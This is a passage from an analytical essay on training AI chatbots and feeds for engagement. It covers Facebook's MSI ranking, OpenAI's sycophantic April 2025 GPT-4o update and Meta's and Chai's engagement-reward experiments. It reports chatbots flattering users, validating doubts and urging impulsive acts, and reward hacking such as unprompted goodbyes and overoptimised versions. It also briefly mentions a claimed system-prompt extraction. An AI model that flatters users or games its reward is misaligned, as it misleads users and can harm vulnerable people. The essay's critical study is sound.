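In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health information helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change for both categories in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much the spread fell.

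The integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg. That April she wrote to colleagues that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced the MSI metric to improve people's well-being, but a material drop in it could now block a change meant to reduce harm.

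The company was more willing to act where it feared violence, and it was already making similar changes in countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post, describes a planned month-long test on 4% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. One group would get a feed without downstream share MSI for any kind of post. For a second group, Facebook would slow the spread of posts that were being reshared quickly, and for a third it would demote posts that had been through at least two reshares. These three groups would make up 3% of users, and the other 1% would be the control group.

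The staff planning the test preferred these measures partly because they didn't depend on recognising harmful posts. Facebook's software for identifying civic content missed a lot of it in many of these countries, so removing the term from civic posts alone would leave much of the problem unaddressed. The staff planned to track inflammatory content and misinformation, along with MSI and the number of visits.

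By 2019 at the latest, researchers had described the side effects of Facebook's ranking to the company and proposed remedies. The loop itself still didn't predict side effects, but the process was no longer blind in the sense used here, because executives were now deciding how much interaction to give up to reduce a known harm. Their delays and refusals show that knowing about a side effect doesn't remove it if the people in charge still judge each remedy by the original metric.

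Facebook's representatives disputed how much blame the ranking deserved. Andy Stone, a spokesman, responded to the Journal's reporting, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The spokeswoman who described the tests said MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to deal with them.

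Backstrom also acknowledged that the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. It later demoted news and civic content more generally. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) discusses the worry that such demotions leave people less informed and more vulnerable to misinformation.

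### Did the ranking change people's politics?

Haugen thought this ranking made people's feeds more extreme. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), she argued that anger is easier to provoke than other emotions, so a system that maximises engagement puts "selective pressure" on content to become more extreme. She cited studies in which Facebook researchers created accounts with no friends and fairly moderate interests, then clicked on whatever Facebook suggested. Within a week, Facebook recommended QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, to one account.

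Those studies have the same weakness as the early audits of YouTube, which is that few people follow every recommendation. They also relied heavily on suggested groups and pages, so they don't cleanly test how News Feed ranked posts. They do show that Facebook's recommendations could lead someone to extreme material quickly, but not how often this happened to real users or whether it changed their beliefs.

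Experiments on users provide better evidence about beliefs. Facebook employees already knew that people used the site less without ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* quotes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook turned ranking off. In 2023, Guess and colleagues published experiments on political attitudes during the 2020 US election. One gave people a chronological feed and another removed reshares. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that neither change had much effect on attitudes in the short run, nor did paying people to stay off the platform entirely.

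A newer experiment from the same election, also backed by Meta, removed posts from repeat sources of untrustworthy material. For three months, this cut exposure to such posts by about 70% for half of the nearly 16,000 consenting users. The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, political polarisation and trust in the media. They found no change in any of them, even among people who had seen the most untrustworthy material, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

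These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months of engagement ranking makes adults' politics noticeably more extreme. Bagchi and colleagues later objected that Facebook had emergency measures in place during the 2020 study. Haugen compared such measures to braking a car. If they were already reducing misinformation in the ordinary feed, comparing that feed with a chronological one would understate the ranking's effect at other times.

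Facebook had also removed the reshare term from civic posts that spring, and it stopped counting angry reactions about a month before the vote. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about the version of MSI that the Polish party complained about in 2019.

Like the experiment with YouTube bots, these experiments also left out the loop in which creators adapt to the ranking. Participants who saw no reshares still lived in a country where parties and publishers wrote for people who did, so comparing the groups could not show whether the ranking changed what politicians chose to say.

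## Why did the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flatter its users?

Facebook took about three years to stop counting angry reactions in its ranking. OpenAI acted faster in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and began withdrawing it within four days. The model was GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default since May 2024 and received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

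### From release to rollback

Complaints began before the update. On 27 March, OpenAI released a version that *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) described as feeling "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". On 22 April, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users found ChatGPT too eager to please.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. In its release note, which BGR reprinted, the company described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

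OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the new version had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and Altman hoped paying users would get it later that day.

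The system prompt may have caused some of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original wording, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the extract is genuine, someone wrote part of the behaviour into the product, with no selection involved. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a prompt can't easily undo flattery once training has built it into a model's parameters. OpenAI said its new prompt removed much of the harm but still replaced the model the next day, which fits his view.

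### A new reward signal

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

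A small model shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than others, while user feedback scores them 0.3 higher. If feedback has a share $a$ of the total weight, the reward for flattery is

$$\Delta r = -0.2(1-a) + 0.3a = 0.5a - 0.2$$

This is negative until $a$ reaches 40%. Say that feedback starts with 30% of the weight and that each of three changes adds eight percentage points. With a starting model that flatters in 10% of its replies and the penalty formula from earlier ($\beta = 10$), training gives these results:

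| Changes included | Weight on feedback | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% |
| One | 38% | 9% |
| Two | 46% | 13% |
| Three | 54% | 18% |

A team that tested any one of the changes would find less flattery than in the starting model. The combination nearly doubles it.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and its post doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have been the most direct way to check. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first statement describes ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the April change was probably more in how the ratings entered the reward and how much they counted than in whether OpenAI used them.

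### How version HH won the tests

Half a year later, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Staff came to call the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

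By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A company spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI pays attention to returns because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". YouTube made a similar argument for watch time, and OpenAI's argument has the same weakness, since people can also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

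HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that it launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it. But OpenAI also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the channel's members never raised their concern in the formal review. Altman's remark about glazing, within a day or so of the launch, also suggests that the flattery was not a complete surprise.

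None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already warned against flattering users or constantly agreeing with them, as Fortune pointed out. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

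The same model could do well with test users and badly in public because A/B tests measure average responses. If most users like a version slightly more and 5% strongly dislike it, its average rating can still go up. But 5% of 500 million users is 25 million people, some of whom will complain publicly. Users may also enjoy praise at first and tire of it later, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

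Small tests are even less likely to detect rare harms. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test has 100,000 people in each group, and the new version raises that rate by a tenth. The expected counts would be about 70 such people in the group with the old version and 77 in the group with the new one, a gap of 7 with a standard error of about 12. Each group would need about 2.7 million people for the gap to reach three standard errors. In any case, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

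### What a choice among five versions can do

If the "handful" was five versions, picking one supplied at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information. Everything HH had learned about flattery came from training, and choosing it for launch changed only how many people would get it.

The final choice could still favour a version that flattered more than its rivals. If flattery is normally distributed among the candidates, the most flattering of five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. If, for example, the previous version flattered in 15% of its replies and the candidates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, even a test that always picked the most flattering candidate would produce a winner at about 35%. Training would account for 15 points of the rise and the final choice for about 5. If the test result correlated with flattery at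 only 0.5, the choice would add about 2 points.

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice could add as much as 17 points, but only because training had already produced some extremely flattering candidates. The earlier cut from many versions to a handful could supply further bits of selection, but these went towards intelligence and safety scores, so they would have increased flattery only if candidates that scored higher also happened to flatter more.

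Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for HH without the company's figures for each candidate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how much HH raised return rates, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of the increase for any metric. Meta has published more about a comparable experiment with engagement training.

### Training on millions of comparisons

Users' choices had helped to shape GPT-4o long before HH. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey) reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped to make the model so sycophantic. A longer version of the article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes the method.

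Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses to the same message and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these preferences into a training signal. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One of them explained that a model trained to copy users' preferences, known as a reward model, can go into the training algorithm, which will then "max out the score". The people judging the replies also wrote the prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse.

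Even if each choice supplies at most one bit, a day's choices could supply hundreds of thousands of times as much information as the final choice among five versions. Much of it would be repetition or noise, but training can apply the rest to every kind of reply.

Before GPT-4o came out, versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

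These details come from unnamed people who worked on the model. Only one of them is the source for the Journal's claim that the approach produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily active users instead of a small but statistically significant one, and that person gave no number or date. The quotation concerns GPT-4o's training on user signals in general, so it isn't evidence of how much HH raised usage.

### The return to GG

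OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the March version that users had already been complaining about. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

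Price's equation also covers this case. OpenAI kept GG because of its scores in mathematics and coding, and its flattery remained because both came from the same set of parameters. Replacing HH with GG undid four weeks of drift, but nothing that had built up earlier. GG may also have seemed restrained next to HH, though it would not have seemed so next to a version from the previous year.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Many of these conversations continued through the spring and summer of 2025, although HH was available for only a few days of that period, which suggests that withdrawing HH did not end the problem. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused such crises, because some of these people might have become ill anyway.

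### Which steps were blind?

The table separates what the selection loops did from what people at OpenAI knew or decided.

| Step | Foresight about flattery | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the thumbs-up signal | OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time | OpenAI |
| Training on the combined reward | Nothing in the loop predicted how the changes would combine | OpenAI |
| A/B test of HH | The metrics didn't separate flattery from usefulness | OpenAI; four unnamed employees on daily returns |
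| Hands-on testing | Testers sensed a problem, and some may have named it | OpenAI; four unnamed employees, one on the vibe check and three on Slack |
| Launch | Managers put the users' response above the testers' doubts | OpenAI |
| Return to GG | Altman had called recent versions sycophantic | Altman's own post |

Training and the A/B test worked without foresight, but the people around them had foreseen the risk, at least in general terms. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had examined how vulnerable people used its technology in 2020. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

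A general risk is easier to foresee than to recognise in a particular model with good test results. The managers who approved HH had to weigh measured gains against a few colleagues' impressions, without a sycophancy score that might have settled the matter. Still, they deliberately chose to trust the metric, and OpenAI itself called this "the wrong call".

### New tests and new drives for usage

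After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also changed its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, according to the text that Low reposted.

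OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company updated another model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its responses. It withdrew the update less than a week later because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. Much as in April, the update had a side effect, but this time OpenAI was already measuring it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users disliked the colder tone, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The strongest selection in this case came from users who had grown attached to GPT-4o and campaigned to keep it.

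In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four unnamed employees. The same month, Altman announced a version that could behave more like "what people liked about 4o" (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI also added a section to its rules for models that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

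Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told a Fortune (2025) conference that a code red was "a way of forcing company focus".

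These statements are compatible if OpenAI gave user signals more weight and strengthened the checks against sycophancy at the same time. As with the accuracy check on the invented chatbot, the outcome depends on which is stronger, and OpenAI's release notes don't include the weights.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with feedback about GPT-4o's warmth in mind, and had let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people choose a friendly chatbot without making it the default for everyone, but someone easily harmed by flattery may choose the friendliest setting.

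User responses continued to shape the default models in 2026. In January, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The company says it bases such changes on continuing experiments. In March, it said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow.

Two weeks after that, another update reduced the use of phrases such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. Such phrases give people a reason to send another message, so selection on engagement would tend to favour them. But OpenAI didn't say in the release note how the model came to use them, and it could equally have learned them from advertisements and articles in its training data.

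### Measurements of sycophancy

No published independent test seems to compare GG, HH and an earlier GPT-4o on the same prompts. Outsiders had little time to study HH before OpenAI withdrew it. Thacker and a friend presented a new test in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) on 30 April, the day after free users got the old version back. On 8 May Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked whether the rollback had solved the problem (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*).

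Researchers can't easily fill the gap now. Developers could once use the current ChatGPT version through a service called chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered dates from November 2024, before both GG and HH.

The result of even a careful comparison might depend on the test. Syco-bench measures how far models side with the user in an argument, copy the user's position, favour ideas credited to the user, and play along with delusions. Models' scores on these four tests are only weakly related, so a version could flatter people's business plans while correcting their delusions, or the reverse.

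OpenAI's own figures show less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a copy of the results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model (a 64% fall) and 4 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. The offline and live results both show large improvements of roughly similar size. But OpenAI chose the test and the baseline, and the copied results don't identify which version of GPT-4o it used.

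Independent tests of newer models still find a good deal of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human annotators judged that 17.0% of GPT-5.4's responses contained excessive praise, compared with 18.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.8% on school mathematics problems but 49.6% on moral questions. Rates also varied by topic when Anthropic used a classifier to study real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall but 38% of those about spirituality. A launch test made up mostly of questions with clear answers would miss most of this sycophancy.

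*FIGS* (2026) tested OpenAI's more recent models over several turns of conversation. It used 390 samples to test for sycophancy and 110 to test whether the models offer validation when it is appropriate. It then repeated the tests with a prompt that emphasised facts.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 53.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, factual prompt | 7.2% | 25.5% |
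| GPT-6 Astra, default | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, factual prompt | 3.1% | 15.5% |

By default, Astra failed sycophancy tests about half as often as Sol. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 because the tests differ. The prompt cut Astra's odds of a sycophantic reply by a factor of about 12. About 14 rounds of selection could have changed the odds by the same factor in the invented chatbot. The prompt also made Astra far more likely to withhold validation that a user should have received.

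## How far does a chatbot's behaviour move when it is trained on engagement?

Meta has published the kind of figures for its assistant, Meta AI, that are missing for OpenAI's version HH. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much predicted heart reactions counted towards the reward, then compared them on real users.

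A user leaves a heart by pressing and holding one of the chatbot's replies, and only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

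This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot will both leave hearts and come back. Even if hearts did make people stay, the effect would be tiny. The largest rise in the experiment, 28%, takes hearts from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. If the odds of retention rise by 8% for every ten percentage points, that increase would raise them by about 0.02%.

### Training on predicted hearts

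The reward model for hearts was trained on a million of the chatbot's replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. It scored a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests. Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show whether the scores stay accurate for a chatbot trained to increase them.

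Training repeatedly sampled four replies to each prompt and made the top-scoring one more likely. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, scored by reward models trained on expert annotations, and a penalty on divergence. They differed in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training each version took 256 processors a day or two.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
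|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1–19% and 19–37%, calculated as if the million prompts in each group were independent. But one user may send hundreds of prompts, and some people give hearts much more freely than others, so the true intervals are wider. The smaller rise could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

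Han and colleagues report that helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by 4% in the lightly trained version and 16% in the heavily trained one. Those percentages mean little, because the score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to 2%. The difference between two scores is more informative. In reward models trained the usual way, it gives the log-odds that an annotator prefers one reply to the other. On that reading, the heavily trained version's fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the original version's reply over its reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the lightly trained version.

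### Goodbyes nobody asked for

The heavily trained version began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it replied with a cheerful goodbye, and when the user typed more, it said goodbye again. The lightly trained version also used "bye" more, but the researchers did not see it repeat itself in this way.

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. If a loop kept replies in proportion to their hearts, as the invented chatbot's loop did with thumbs-ups, one round would double the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 1.44%, and a second would raise it to about 2.9%. The two measured shares, 2.0% and 2.8%, correspond to about one and a half rounds and just under two.

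The agreement is only illustrative, because some number of rounds would fit almost any rise. Meta's training also worked differently, using about 10,000 steps, three reward models and a penalty. Tripling the weight on hearts made the rise in the log-odds of "bye" only a third larger, whereas the penalty formula from earlier predicts that the rise should roughly triple.

The word "bye" may not be what earns the hearts either. People often give a heart as they leave, which is also when a goodbye is appropriate. Best-of-4 sampling compares replies to the same message, so its effect on the use of "bye" depends on how much the word raises the predicted chance of a heart at that point in the conversation, which the researchers don't report.

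Extra goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. With the larger weight, about 21,000 more replies in every million contained "bye". If these replies earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

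Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. This change was larger than the one in goodbyes and went in the same direction. A metric that counted further messages would probably favour such questions, so two companies that both say they train on engagement could push their chatbots in opposite directions.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users seldom mark with a heart. Its developers therefore relied on the other two reward models to protect accuracy and safety, and they avoided giving this one more weight because of what they call "friendliness hacks".

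### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta's character chatbots, which people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, went through more rounds. Nie and colleagues developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, about one a month. A seven-day A/B test of each post-launch version measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at least once.

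The table also gives win rates, the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's.

| Version | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | 3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
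| 12 | 0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 2.1% | 19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 8.8% | 11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth. Six raised both, and for four of those both gains were statistically significant.

These are large effects for A/B tests. If every lift lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by 21% and depth by 74% in about seven months, whereas Airbnb's search team took eighteen months to gain 6%. But a young product has more room to improve than a mature search engine. New features also helped. Version 9 gained breadth because characters could draw pictures on request, and version 10 benefited from characters that sent pictures unprompted.

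Training on recent data made a substantial difference. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched 61% of annotators' choices in that month's live chats but only 50% in October's, no better than guessing.

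The share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and about half of that rise came before the launch. Breaches of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a standard test of basic programming, the unmodified Llama model scored 86%, version 7 scored 67% and version 14 scored 56%. This is a large drop in an ability that no one was trying to reduce, though people who talk to a fictional character may never notice it.

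The average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, even though the researchers removed all emojis before the reward model scored the replies. They attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Another possibility, which the Price equation allows, is that emojis spread because they accompanied cheerful wording, which was still scored.

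### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely moved. Its win rate on internal conversations, which came from staff, contractors and content specialists, was below 50%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot's replies beyond the range in which the reward model was reliable, which is overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' terms.

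They responded by setting a ceiling. Win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Best-of-N sampling gives an idea of how much selection that allows. If a reward model picks the best of $N$ replies from the old version, the winner scores higher than another reply from that version with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

A win rate of 65% corresponds to an $N$ of about 1.9, so the ceiling limits each new version to slightly less improvement over the last than choosing the better of two replies would give. Version 12 exceeded this only slightly, with an $N$ of about 2.4.

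There is little evidence for setting the ceiling at 65% in particular. Version 11 had exceeded it with excellent results. Version 14 reached 68.1% after the team had adopted the ceiling, although a second reward model put it at 64.0%. Its gain in breadth was the largest of any version. The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning, since it was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But one failure is too few to show which signal is more reliable.

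### Why annotators supplied most of the reward

After launch, the team had millions of conversations it could use to predict users' reactions, but its main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The reward models that predicted users' reactions had four faults.

Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's developers had the opposite problem, because Composer could avoid a penalty by asking questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had described, and it also resembles the goodbyes that hearts encouraged in Meta AI.

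Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of positive and negative reactions than other kinds do. A reward model can therefore predict these reactions well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply. It can also credit a reply for a good mood that began several turns earlier.

Annotators follow guidelines, and the team can check their choices and filter out pairs that differ mainly in length or number of emojis. The annotators' judgements are still noisy. Even on pairs where three annotators agreed, the trained reward models matched their choice only 71–73% of the time.

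Users' reactions kept a smaller role. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped rank candidate replies for the next training set, but were not part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Engagement was still the goal, since annotators judged how engaging the replies were and the A/B tests measured how much people used the product. By relying on annotators, Meta avoided some of the incidental factors that affect when people press a button, but training could still favour engaging replies that are harmful.

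### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on the app that used best-of-4 sampling and left the chatbot's parameters unchanged.

The method needed no paid raters because it counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking afterwards. A reward model trained on 12 million of these examples made the average conversation 51% longer. Another, trained on the same number of examples to predict that the user would not ask for a different reply, increased the average length by 21%. Choosing the best of four samples applies at most about 0.9 bits of selection, by the best-of-N bound, but the app repeated that choice for every reply.

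Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14%, but took four times as much computation. Adding an artificial one-second wait shortened conversations by 3%. A tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples.

Chai also ran a thirty-day test on new users, with smaller reward models trained on three different targets. The figures are improvements over the same chatbot with no reward model.

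| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

Of Chai's three training targets, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Users may send another message to correct a mistake or repeat a request, so a further message isn't always a good sign. Asking for a different reply is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction.

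The retention figures have error margins of about 4.5 percentage points each, and Irvine and colleagues don't say whether these are standard errors or confidence intervals. If they are standard errors, the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is only just statistically significant.

The paper is an unfinished company preprint. Several results still have "X%" in place of a number, and the text contains a reminder to add an explanation. According to the abstract, conversations grew by up to 70%, but the largest increase in the tables is 51%. That increase and the 23.6% in the thirty-day test come from different experiments, so the gap between them doesn't show that the effect faded.

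A later Chai study found that even a change involving no training could raise engagement. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly chose one of three small chatbots to write each reply. Each chatbot saw the whole conversation, including the others' replies. Over thirty days, the mixture did better on engagement and retention than any of the three alone or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The researchers credit the variety of the replies. They give the size of each group as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

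### What the companies' figures leave out

Most of the company tests were short. Chai usually measured conversation length over about twelve hours, and Meta tested its characters for a week. Han and colleagues don't say how long their test ran. A cheerful new tone may draw extra heart reactions only until people get used to it, and none of these tests is known to have run long enough to rule that out. Chai's thirty-day tests are better in this respect, and in them its advantage in retention grew during the month.

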